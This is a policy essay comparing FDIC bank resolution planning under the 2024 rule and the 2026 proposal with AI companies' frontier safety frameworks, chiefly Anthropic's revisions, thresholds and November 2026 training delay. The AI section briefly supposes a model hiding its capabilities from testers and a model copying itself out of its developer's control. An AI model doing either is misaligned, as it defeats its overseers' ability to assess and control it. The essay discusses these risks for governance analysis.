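The IDI rule, for example, requires a bank to list its key staff, because the FDIC has to know whom to call when it takes over. Travis Hill, the FDIC's chairman, argued in 2023, and repeated in October 2025, that the list matters less than the bank's ability to produce an accurate one on the day it fails.

Suppose a bank's plan lists 200 people, and 15% of them leave or change jobs each year. After 18 months, about 43 entries are wrong. After three years, when the next plan is due, about 77 are. A bank that can pull the names from its payroll system in an hour avoids the problem, however old its plan is. The same applies to deposits, cash and loans, which change every day. When the FDIC asked potential buyers what they would want to see, they mentioned things a bank already prepares for its own managers, such as internal risk reports and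 current liquidity figures.

Because bridge banks tend to lose value, Hill also wants planning to aim for a weekend sale, with a short period of running the bank as the fallback. On this view, a written account of a hypothetical failure is of little use. Sanneh (2026), in *FDIC's Hill proposes fundamental resolution-planning reform*, reported that Hill wanted to replace lengthy narratives with rapid access to operating data.

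Comptroller Jonathan Gould would go further. In January 2026 he called for an end to IDI plans, according to S&P Global. That June he told the FDIC's board that its time was better spent on the agency's own ability to handle failures than on "the compliance exercise known as resolution planning" (Gould 2026, *Full Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould*). He also wants to change the FDIC's structure and staffing so that its officials have less reason to expand resolution planning again.

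That is a charge of paper compliance, and the 2023 bank failures lend it some support. But the people who had not read the plans that March worked for the FDIC, which gives us more reason to doubt that the plans were used than that banks learned anything by writing them.

### From the 2024 rule to the 2026 proposal

In 2021 the FDIC said it would put more weight on talking to banks and testing them. Its 2024 rule let it require any covered bank to demonstrate the capabilities described in its plan, and find a plan not credible if verifiable capabilities and data did not support it. A director who voted against the rule in June 2024 noted in a statement (FDIC, 2024) that the agency expected costs to rise modestly for some large banks because it planned more testing.

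Hill also voted against it, and by April 2025 was running the agency. Hill said the rule was based on the "wrong lessons" from 2023, according to American Banker's *FDIC's Travis Hill previews new resolution standards*. Within days, the FDIC waived parts of the rule by publishing answers to frequently asked questions rather than amending it. The June 2026 proposal would make those changes permanent and add many more.

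| | 2024 rule | After the April 2025 waivers | June 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | $50 billion or more in assets, with full plans from $100 billion | The same | $100 billion or more, adjusted for inflation from 2030 |
| Strategy | A bridge bank, unless the bank justified something else | Any strategy the FDIC could reasonably carry out | None |
| Failure scenario | Required | Waived | None |
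| What the FDIC judges | Whether the plan is credible | Mainly the quality and thoroughness of the filing | Whether the filing meets the requirements in all material respects |
| Capability tests | The FDIC may require them | The same; data room tests began in 2026 | No power to require them |
| Board approval and public section | Both required | Both required | Neither required |

The proposal would remove more than half of the required content. Much of that is guesswork that the FDIC would have to redo anyway, such as a valuation of the bank in a hypothetical crisis. Other cuts would remove information about what a bank can do. According to Cleary Gottlieb, banks would no longer have to report the results of their own exercises or identify what would make it hard to separate the bank from its parent. They would also no longer have to recommend how to keep key staff during a resolution,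 although the FDIC depended on the failed banks' employees in 2023.

Some of the additions come directly from that experience. A bank would have to list any staff who also work for an affiliate, and any contracts that let a supplier stop work or change its prices when the bank fails. It would also have to report its daily cutoff times for deposits and loans, because the FDIC needs to know when it can halt or redirect money on the night of a closure.

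Oddly, the proposal keeps the list of key staff, Hill's own example, but drops the power to test whether the bank could produce a current one. It also ends the shorter filings that banks now make between full plans. A bank would have to report major changes such as a merger, but ordinary staff turnover would go unrecorded for three years.

The FDIC estimates that the changes would save banks about $68 million, averaged over 12 years. The number of banks covered would fall from 48 to 32.

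Comments on the proposal closed on 31 August 2026, and it does not appear to have become final by early December. The FDIC has excused every covered bank from filing in 2027, and the first filings under a new rule would be due at least 270 days after it took effect. The previous pause began in 2018 and was one reason Signature had no plan when it failed. The current pause is shorter so far, and the FDIC has recent filings from many of the banks, but a bank that grows quickly during the pause may again have nothing on file.

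### A discount for filling a data room

On the same day, the FDIC proposed to pay banks for some of the proof it would no longer demand. Banks pay quarterly premiums into the deposit insurance fund. Each bank's premium is a rate, set according to its risk, multiplied by a base of roughly its total assets minus its tangible equity. Large banks could lower that rate by up to one basis point (0.01%) a year, half of it for each of two things. Sullivan & Cromwell's *FDIC Proposes Revisions to Insured Depository Institution Resolution Planning Rule* (2026) sets out the terms:

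- A bank earns the first half by filling a virtual data room within 48 hours with everything a bidder would need. It gets at least four weeks' notice, repeats the test every three years, and receives nothing if any requested item is missing.
- It earns the second half by agreeing to give the FDIC temporary access to its general ledger and its core data on deposits and loans, so that the agency can build systems to receive that data after a sudden failure.

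On a base of $100 billion, each half of the discount is worth $5 million a year, or $15 million between data room tests. A bank acting purely on cost will take part if becoming and staying ready costs less than that. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, the discount gives the bank a private reason to do work whose benefits would otherwise go to the insurance fund.

The 48-hour limit fits the 2023 failures reasonably well. If the FDIC had asked SVB for its data on the evening of Thursday 9 March, when it learned that the bank might fail, the data room would have been full by Saturday evening. Bidders would have had only about a day to study a $209 billion bank, but the FDIC had nothing comparable to offer them that weekend.

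The notice period is harder to defend. A bank with four weeks' warning can bring in extra staff, clean up its loan files and rehearse, but a failing bank can do none of this. A test at a few days' notice would show more about how the bank normally keeps its records, though more banks would fail the test over minor omissions.

The two discounts would also start at different times. Banks would receive the data room discount only after every bank that signed up at the start had taken the test, which could take a year. The access discount would start in the first quarter after a bank agreed to take part, but the FDIC expects to need four years to work through all the participants. Some banks could therefore receive the access discount for years before handing over any data, and would have to repay it only if they then refused to do so.

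The FDIC estimates that the discount, if every eligible bank earned it in full, and a separate one-point cut for all large banks would together reduce premiums by about $3.4 billion a year. The two cuts are the same size, so the discount would cost the fund roughly $1.7 billion a year. Over 21 years that would add up to about $35.5 billion, the FDIC's first estimate of what SVB, Signature and First Republic together cost the fund, and better data rooms are unlikely to save that much.

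But that comparison is unfair if the FDIC would have cut premiums anyway. The fund stood at 1.43% of insured deposits in early 2026, above the legal minimum of 1.35%, and the full discount would only return large banks to the rates they paid before 2023. Small banks would get the same two-point cut with no conditions. In that case, the FDIC is holding back half of a planned cut until large banks show they are ready, which costs the fund nothing extra.

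The reward for readiness works only while the FDIC holds back half of the two-point premium cut. The American Bankers Association has asked for the two-point cut to apply to banks of every size, the ABA Banking Journal reports. If the FDIC agreed, it would have to find another reward, or reduce premiums below their earlier level to pay for it.

### Giving up the power to insist

According to the ABA Banking Journal (2026), the FDIC announced in December 2025 that it would test how quickly banks could fill its data room, an ability it called "essential". Hill (2026) told Congress on 4 June, in *Oversight of Prudential Regulators*, that these tests had recently begun. Three weeks later the FDIC proposed to give up the power to require them.

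The likely reason is legal. Critics, including Gould, have long questioned whether Congress authorised the IDI rule, which the FDIC wrote under its general powers. The FDIC has much clearer authority to charge banks according to risk. Sullivan & Cromwell thinks the FDIC replaced compulsory tests with a discount partly to put the tests on firmer legal ground. That is a sensible motive, since a bank could challenge a compulsory test in court, perhaps at the worst possible time.

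The drawback is that banks choose whether to be tested. Banks with disorganized loan records or managers busy with rapid growth are more likely to opt out, and the FDIC most needs to know about those banks. SVB would have given up roughly $10 million a year by declining the data room test. That may not have been enough to persuade its managers, who did not test the bank's ability to borrow from the Federal Reserve in 2022, when far more was at stake.

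The FDIC would at least learn something from a refusal, and its examiners could follow it up. The discount would also reach banks with between $30 billion and $100 billion in assets, which would no longer file anything under the main proposal. But because the test is voluntary, a high pass rate would be weak evidence that the banks that did not volunteer are ready.

The retreat from compulsion goes beyond written plans. Since 2016 the FDIC has required banks with at least two million deposit accounts to build systems that calculate, account by account, how much of each customer's money is insured. These systems are costly working capabilities. According to *The FDIC Is Taking Back a Job It Handed 31 Big Banks* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, the FDIC's board voted unanimously at the end of October 2026 to propose scrapping the requirement, which applies to 31 banks. So the FDIC is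 taking on work that banks had done as well as moving from documents to demonstrations, and one change does not always accompany the other.

### The case for a compulsory plan

When the FDIC proposed the stricter rule in 2023, the Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund, a coalition of more than 200 consumer, labour and civic groups, said it would strengthen banks' plans. In announcing the final rule, the FDIC (2024) said that enhanced standards would support an efficient and effective resolution.

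The best argument for that position is that a data room helps only if somebody wants to buy the bank. If nobody will buy the whole bank over a weekend, the FDIC has to sell it in pieces, as it did with Signature. The 2024 rule made banks identify parts that the FDIC could separate and sell, and describe the obstacles to selling them. The proposal would end that analysis.

Hill responds that the FDIC should do this analysis itself, since it will run the sale. That argument is less convincing because the agency's planning division is short of staff. A bank's own analysis might be self-serving, but it would be available on the weekend the bank failed.

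The sharpest criticism in the 2026 comments came from the other side. The eight largest US banking groups, through their trade body, the Financial Services Forum (2026), said their banks should not have to file at all. They argued that the FDIC would never be receiver of the bank, because all eight plan for a single point of entry, and that it already gets most of the same information through their Title I plans. Hill had raised the same question in 2025.

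This assumes that the strategy works. If the parent's money ran out before it filed for bankruptcy, the bank could fail too, and the FDIC would be selling it without a filing designed for that purpose. A group can reasonably object to giving the FDIC the same facts twice, but it can't reasonably object by treating its preferred outcome as certain.

The Forum also wanted its members to receive the full discount immediately for the data rooms they already maintain, unless regulators had found a specific fault in them. For a bank with a base of $2 trillion, that would be worth $200 million a year. The discount would reward work that the Title I reviews had already forced the banks to do, without changing what they do now. The FDIC could still justify it as fair to banks that had prepared early, but it would be paying for a capability it can already require through Title I.

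The Forum was more persuasive on the details of the test. It objected that a bank should not lose the whole reward over a single missing item, and that the FDIC should define the requirements in advance. It opposed giving the agency routine access to live systems, because the data include personal information and trade secrets. Gould, who has dealt with a data breach at the Comptroller's own office, shares the worry about security. The Forum suggested that banks practise transferring made-up data, which would reduce that risk. But this would show only that the connection works, and bidders need to know whether the real loan files are complete.

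### What rehearsals have turned up

Hill gave Congress no results from the first data room tests, so the evidence that exercises reveal problems missed in reviews of written plans comes from elsewhere. The clearest American case is the 2024 review of the largest groups' derivatives, in which the faults appeared only when regulators asked for a fresh calculation. Reading the plans more closely would probably not have revealed them, because a reader cannot tell from a written figure whether anyone can reproduce it.

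A separate FDIC rule requires banks in trouble to keep detailed records of their derivatives and similar contracts in a set format. Cleary Gottlieb reports Hill's view that banks have generally struggled to comply in time, and that the data they do supply are of marginal value to the FDIC's decisions. The trouble complying is a weakness in the banks, but the data's marginal value is a weakness in the FDIC's request, which the agency could discover only by receiving the data and trying to use them.

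Exercises also test the authority that will have to act. As receiver for the banks that failed in 2023, the FDIC took over the $273 billion they had borrowed from the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve charged a penalty rate that cost the insurance fund about $1 billion, and the FDIC needed nearly nine months to repay the loans. It later raised cash more cheaply by packaging the banks' assets through the Federal Financing Bank, a government lender, but its first such deal came six months after the failures. No bank's plan could have covered that delay, and a test of the banks alone would not have revealed it. The FDIC now wants to be able to complete such deals within days.

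Hill has started on the FDIC's side of the problem, with cross-training for staff from other divisions and a scheme to approve non-bank bidders before a failure. The access half of the discount also addresses that side, since it is meant to show whether the FDIC's systems can read what a failing bank sends.

### Public findings in Britain, dry runs in the euro area

The Bank of England has kept its tests compulsory and names the banks in its results. Under its resolvability assessment framework, each major UK bank has to judge whether it could absorb its losses and stay funded, keep operating while the authorities restructured it, and coordinate with them and the public. The bank publishes a summary of its conclusions, and the Bank of England then publishes its own. Its first assessment, in June 2022, covered eight firms and found shortcomings at HSBC, Lloyds and Standard Chartered. It published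 a second in August 2024.

Much of this is still a judgment on material that banks submit, not a live test like a 48-hour data room. The pressure comes from publicity, because investors and rivals can see which banks have fallen short, and a later assessment can show whether a bank has caught up. Under the American proposal, an unready bank would lose a discount, and even the short public section of its filing would disappear.

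Euro-area authorities rely more on rehearsal. In 2020 the Single Resolution Board, which plans for the failure of the area's largest banks, set out what it expected those banks to be able to do and told them to prove it through dry runs. In a rehearsal of a bail-in, for example, a bank starts with an invented loss. It has to extract a list of every debt that the authorities could write down, put the debts in legal order, apply the loss and produce figures that match its accounts. The exercise fails if the bank's systems record the same bond in two places, even if its written plan describes each step correctly.

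The European Central Bank, which supervises the same banks while they are healthy, has encouraged dry runs of recovery plans since 2018. Managers and directors act out a crisis, from the first warning indicator to a decision on whether to sell assets. A dry run can show how long it takes to assemble the board and whether the figures arrive in time. Unless someone also works through the accounts, it is poorly suited to revealing the problem Credit Suisse found in 2023, that the sale itself would damage the parent's capital.

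Unlike American banks under the FDIC's proposal, banks in Europe cannot opt out of the test. But the European authorities mostly keep the results for individual banks confidential, so outsiders have little way of telling how demanding the test was.

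## Commitments that the author can rewrite: frontier safety frameworks

Unlike banks in Europe, which cannot opt out of the tests their regulators set, the companies that build the most capable AI models mostly design their own tests, choose their own pass marks and can change both. Some frontier safety frameworks have still led companies to spend money and hold back work, although this freedom would suggest that they have the least effect of the four kinds of plan. The companies have also rewritten their frameworks, sometimes shortly before a promise would have become expensive to keep.

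### From a test to a release decision

Take a developer that worries its next model could help someone make a biological weapon. Under a typical framework it goes through five steps:

1. It tests the model. For example, people with basic scientific training try to plan a dangerous procedure, some with the model's help and some with only the internet, and the developer compares their results.
2. It checks the results against a capability threshold that it wrote in advance.
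3. If the model has crossed the threshold, the developer adds safeguards. Some limit use, such as filters that block dangerous questions and answers. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copied them could strip out the filters.
4. Senior staff decide whether the safeguards are good enough to release the model or continue training it. If they are not, the developer holds back.
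5. As it learns more, the developer revises the framework.

Testers can easily underestimate a model at the first step. Suppose it completes a hard task in 20% of attempts. A tester who tries once will probably record a failure, but a tester or attacker who tries ten times has an 89% chance of at least one success. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its policy's history page that some of its 2024 tests did not use repeated attempts, though it thought a serious underestimate was unlikely.

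The three best-known frameworks follow this outline but set their thresholds differently. The Anthropic column below comes from *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December. The other two columns describe the versions that METR compared in December 2025.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
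|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for biological and chemical weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making and using weapons that could be catastrophic | "High": meaningful help to novices in making known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Help to people with low to medium resources that adds to expected harm on a severe scale |
| Next threshold up | The model can replace the few experts able to design a new weapon | "Critical": the model lets an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or makes one without human help | No second biological level in METR's summary |
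| Other risks covered | Sabotage by AI systems; automated research | Cyber attacks; AI that improves itself | Cyber attacks; manipulation; automated research; AI with harmful aims |
| Consequence of crossing | Planned protections, with a stricter standard recommended to the whole industry | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development too | Stronger security and limits on use, with conditions for halting release or development |

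OpenAI's comparison with 2021 matters because AI improves in small steps. If each new model gave a novice 10% more help than the last, no single release would look like a significant change, but eight releases would more than double the help. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline reveals that total increase. Anthropic also uses a fixed baseline, from 2023, for its threshold on new weapons.

### What the documents commit companies to

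*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks then in existence against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria came from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and covered how a company finds, measures and reduces risks, and how it organises itself to do so. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere, a Canadian developer, lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

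They also calculated that a company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was largest in governance, where such a company would score 75% and the median was 20%. This weakens the argument that stronger commitments are impractical, since at least one competitor had already made each of them.

The study's most important finding is that most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps such as pausing development, and often left unclear who had the final say. If a developer promised to hold back a model when testers defeated its filters in more than 5% of attempts, an outsider with the test results could tell whether it had kept its word. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model above its High threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. That promise may be sincere but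 impossible to check, because it depends on what OpenAI considers sufficient.

A firmer promise would start from how much risk the company will accept. Suppose it will tolerate a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that its model contributes to a catastrophe, and estimates that the chance without safeguards is 1 in 50. The safeguards must then remove 95% of the risk, and the company can test whether they do. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining such a tolerance.

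### Do the standards of aviation fit?

That calculation also illustrates the best objection to the scoring. An aviation regulator can set a maximum failure rate because aircraft fly millions of hours and engineers can count the failures. Nobody has a comparable record of catastrophes caused with the help of AI, so the 1 in 50 would be a guess. Going from a risk figure to a requirement for filters is no more reliable. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting past a filter, about 64% of attackers who tried 20 times would succeed at least once. A company that had to publish a number might produce something like BP's figure for recovering spilled oil, which was precise and badly wrong.

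Anthropic defends itself with a similar argument. It says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which safeguards will be enough, so it now asks for a strong argument that the risk is contained. Stelling and colleagues accept that AI differs from older industries, which learned gradually from accidents. Some AI harms could be irreversible, and a model might hide its capabilities from testers. They conclude that these differences call for more planning in advance, but the same differences make such planning harder to do well.

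But the objection does not apply to risk officers or internal audit, where the comparison with banks and airlines seems fair. A company needs no accident statistics to appoint a risk officer or to have internal auditors check whether staff follow the framework. Stelling and colleagues found that the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, although Anthropic scored 75%, and that seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

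A more awkward problem is that the study scored documents, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The study also checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. The scores are for the 2025 frameworks, and Anthropic has since rewritten the one that came first.

Other studies have tried to score what companies do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) graded 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the US government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. That figure probably understates their security, because the grades were based on what companies had disclosed, and a company with good security has reasons not to describe it. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, publishes an AI Safety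 Index with a wider range of measures, and in July 2025 it gave no company better than a C+.

### Safeguards that companies switched on

The clearest cases of a framework changing a company's conduct date from 2025. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May, it added the ASL-3 protections, which its policy reserved for models whose ability to help with weapons of mass destruction passed a set threshold. These included filters, limits on who could use the model without the filters, rewards for outsiders who found ways around them, and tighter security for the model's weights.

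Anthropic had not concluded that the model could give such help. Since October 2024 its policy had required an argument that a model was far enough below the threshold, and the company could not make that argument for Opus 4. OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks online for users. It treated the product as having High capability in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

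Both companies therefore acted on doubt, which few triggers in banking allow. Each had to show that its model was safe enough to go without the extra protections, so uncertainty led to more caution instead of delay. The response was also modest enough to justify on weak evidence, because a false alarm does not destroy the company. Filters use computing power and sometimes block a biologist's legitimate question.

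It is harder to know what the two companies would have done without their frameworks. Neither wants its product linked to a biological attack, so both had reasons to install filters anyway. Neither announced a launch delay, so the thresholds seem to have changed the conditions of release but not the date. This real effect placed a moderate burden on the companies, but it does not show that a company would hold back a product it could not make safe in time.

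### Late papers and narrow definitions

Companies have been less reliable about publishing evidence. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but took about three weeks to publish a first, short safety document. Google explained that the release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying the model was not at the frontier.

In each case the company decided whether the release belonged to the category that required a document. Deciding that a release falls outside the category is more comfortable than breaking a promise and has much the same result. Anthropic's current policy gives the company similar discretion. Anthropic promises a full risk report every three to six months, and also an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier ones. Anthropic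 makes that determination, so it also decides when the 30 days begin.

In October 2024 Anthropic itself disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It had also run one set of tests without properly establishing the safety margin that its policy required. The disclosure is to its credit, since no outsider would have noticed a three-day delay. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed to track its own compliance better and make its policy more flexible. It then extended the deadline to six months, whereas a bank that filed its living will late could not extend its own deadline.

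### Promises that depend on rivals

Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind has argued more generally that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless the whole industry adopts them. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) notes that Anthropic has also allowed for weakening its safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without them.

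The reasoning behind such clauses is sound, because filters on one model prevent little if another company already offers an equally capable, unprotected model that can explain how to make a weapon. However, Stelling and colleagues warn that companies that measure risk against one another could weaken their standards together. One careless release would let every other company relax its safeguards, and the company that stood to gain would decide whether its rival's safeguards were comparable.

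Anthropic went much further in February 2026, when it withdrew its unconditional promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. That promise had applied whatever its rivals did, though it allowed some flexibility. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, if the company could not put the required safeguards in place immediately, it had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

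In its current policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. It promises to delay development or release in two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model (one that crosses its threshold for automated research) and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show they have contained catastrophic risk, and Anthropic's own protections are weaker than theirs. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

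Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If a careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the company that stopped loses its influence and its ability to do safety research. Suppose, using invented figures, that a careful developer adds 1 percentage point to the yearly risk of a catastrophe and two careless ones add 3 each, for a total of 7. The careful one stops, and its customers and researchers move to the others. If each rival's contribution then rises to 3.5, the total is still 7 and the pause has achieved nothing. If each rises only to 3.2, the total falls to 6.4. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on how rivals would respond, and there is little evidence about that because no leading developer has stopped for long.

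The company's own view of how it influences rivals complicates the claim. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that rivals copy good practices because they attract recruits and customers, which he calls a "Race to the Top". If that is right, a company that visibly paused might lead others to pause too. Both claims can hold if rivals copy easy practices and ignore demanding ones, but then a company's example would have the least effect where it matters most.

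The rewrite divided people who had supported such policies. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, concluded in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that it was better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company would not follow in practice, but feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. An unconditional promise put pressure on companies. One of the people who developed the idea with METR in 2023 recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the first goal was to make companies work urgently on safeguards, since they would otherwise be unable to build the next model.

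Anthropic has tried to recreate that pressure by publishing a list of goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and grading itself against them, though it says they are not hard commitments. One goal was to find more ways round its own filters than all the outside participants in its reward scheme could. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Such goals can speed up useful work, but a company that misses one only has to explain itself, whereas under the old policy it would have had to stop.

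### A threshold met by forecast

The rewritten policy soon faced a test. One of its thresholds concerns AI that automates AI research, which could make all the other dangers arrive sooner. Anthropic reaches this threshold if a model can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

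Progress has "doubled" in speed here when two years of normal progress happen in one. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use 3 times as much computing power each year and make their methods 3 times as efficient, so effective scale grows 9-fold in one year and 81-fold in two. Doubling the speed therefore means growing 81-fold in a single year, far more than 18-fold.

On 10 November 2026, in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that it did not think its newest released model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one concerns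 a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

Acting on a forecast is sensible because research speed is measured after the research is done. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that it had recognised a significant acceleration only after it had happened. A bank's capital ratio lags in the same way. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check. According to Zinner, Anthropic does not identify the future models in the filing or say how much acceleration it expects from them.

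How close the models were to the threshold in the summer is disputed. In its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which read a private version of the report, calculated that the company's own figures implied 1.97. In the example above, a factor of 1.97 would mean growth of about 76 times in a year instead of 81. If the normal rate of progress had been 2% lower than estimated, the factor would have passed 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

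METR had unusual access and could publish an opinion that Anthropic did not share, but Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from what METR published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. The public therefore has METR's conclusions but little of the evidence behind them. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC also keep most of a living will secret, but they can reject it, whereas METR can only disagree.

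At this threshold, Anthropic's policy calls for the company to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for threats, including threats from its own staff and models. The company also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests for harmful tendencies in its models. The policy requires an outside review if a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. It is unclear whether this requirement has taken effect, because the November decision was based on future models.

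### Six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well it acts as people intend. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), no security incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others.

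This is the best candidate so far for a framework that binds. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead.

Yet the framework probably did not require the decision. Companies so close together can hardly have clear evidence that no rival will soon build an equally capable model, so the first of Anthropic's two promises to delay would not apply. The second applies only with strong evidence that every such competitor has contained the risk, which Anthropic has not claimed to have. The company seems to have used the discretion its policy allows, for purposes that match the measures planned for the threshold it had just declared met. The policy may have influenced the decision by making staff prepare for reaching that threshold.

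Anthropic was also under other pressures. That month a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory, and more than 100 people protested outside its offices on the day its shares began trading. Outsiders cannot see the original training schedule, so they have to take the company's word that there was a delay. The staff transfers are better evidence, since hundreds of employees would know if they had not happened. Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher after the announcement. Investors may not have thought the delay expensive, or they may have been reacting to something else.

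A second decision roughly indicates how much competition limits what one company will do alone. Amodei wants a law that would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. It also plans to publish a policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

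### Learning or retreat

Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Because the company records every change and usually gives a reason, its revisions are easier to judge than those of most developers. The most telling are these:

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three | The short interval favoured frequent tests over thorough ones | Looser |
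| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop any sophisticated insider; before, only those working for a state were exempt | Few employees could steal a model, and the main danger was misuse by many users | Looser |
| February 2026 | Promise to pause made to depend on rivals; risk reports and public goals added | A lone pause could leave careless developers setting the pace | Looser on pausing, stricter on disclosure |
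| April 2026 | The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, can demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers | None stated | Stricter |
| July 2026 | Threshold for automated research not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI makes it much faster than it would otherwise be | A steady trend gives little reason to expect runaway acceleration | Narrower threshold |

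On the whole, Anthropic has relaxed the rules on what it may do while requiring itself to explain more. There are exceptions, such as a threshold it added in March 2025 for help to state weapons programmes.

Each reason is defensible on its own. A rule written in 2023 about models that did not yet exist was bound to contain mistakes, and a company that could never correct them would be following a fantasy document. Frequent, hurried tests may well be worse than thorough ones. A change looks like learning if the reason for it would still hold even if the old rule had been no burden to the company. The October 2024 change meets this standard fairly easily, because a poor test misleads the company as much as anyone else.

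The timing of these changes is less reassuring. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before first applying it, to Claude Opus 4. It narrowed the research threshold on 8 July 2026, and its August report assessed its models as of a week later and found them just below that threshold. This does not prove bad faith, because people study a rule's wording most closely when they are about to use it, so honest corrections will also cluster then. But the risk in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example arises at the same moment, when a sensible person finds good reasons not to do what they promised.

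Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Trust, and the company must publish them by the day they take effect. It does not have to consult the public first, as US regulators generally do when they amend a rule. A developer could make its revisions more credible by applying looser wording only to models it had not yet begun to train. It could then still update the policy as it learned more, but could not loosen it to excuse a model it was already training or had finished.

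Outsiders have less information about most other companies' revisions. Stelling and colleagues found several that weakened commitments or made them less specific without a clear justification. When a company does not publish a list of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a revision corrects a mistake or retreats from a commitment.

### When prevention has failed

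Unlike living wills, frontier safety frameworks have little to say about what happens once the harm has begun.

Mengesha gives examples of events for which current frameworks have no clear triggers or procedures. A model might copy itself out of its developer's control but be unable to improve itself, so nobody would know how dangerous it was. Criminals might use AI agents on a large scale, or an attack on computer systems might disable the safety controls in biological laboratories. Several organisations, perhaps including rival developers, cloud companies and governments, would have to act at once, and they might be discussing the problem together for the first time.

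Anthropic's policy covers tests, safeguards, monitoring and reports in detail, and in it the company promises to give policymakers recommendations on early detection and response for new biological weapons. The policy sets out no procedure for withdrawing a model that is already doing harm, or for warning others if its weights are stolen. Anthropic says it keeps separate documents for legal duties that go beyond the policy, so it may have such plans elsewhere. It does have a procedure for a smaller kind of failure, the discovery of a new way round its filters. It aims to patch the filters quickly, and to adjust the model's instructions if it cannot.

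Coglianese and Lazer's model of planning would predict this neglect, because most of the benefit of standby staff and emergency exercises goes to people outside the company that pays for them. Companies may also be reluctant to say in advance how they would respond, because regulators and competitors could hold them to it.

There is a reasonable case for putting prevention first, because a developer cannot take back stolen weights and a response plan cannot undo a pandemic. Mengesha agrees that prevention remains the better use of effort against the worst outcomes, but argues that because it will sometimes fail, additional effort may achieve more on response, which has received so little. Many foreseeable failures are also partly reversible. For example, a developer can switch off access to a model that runs on its own computers within minutes, if someone has the authority to do so and has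 considered the effects on the hospitals and businesses that depend on it.

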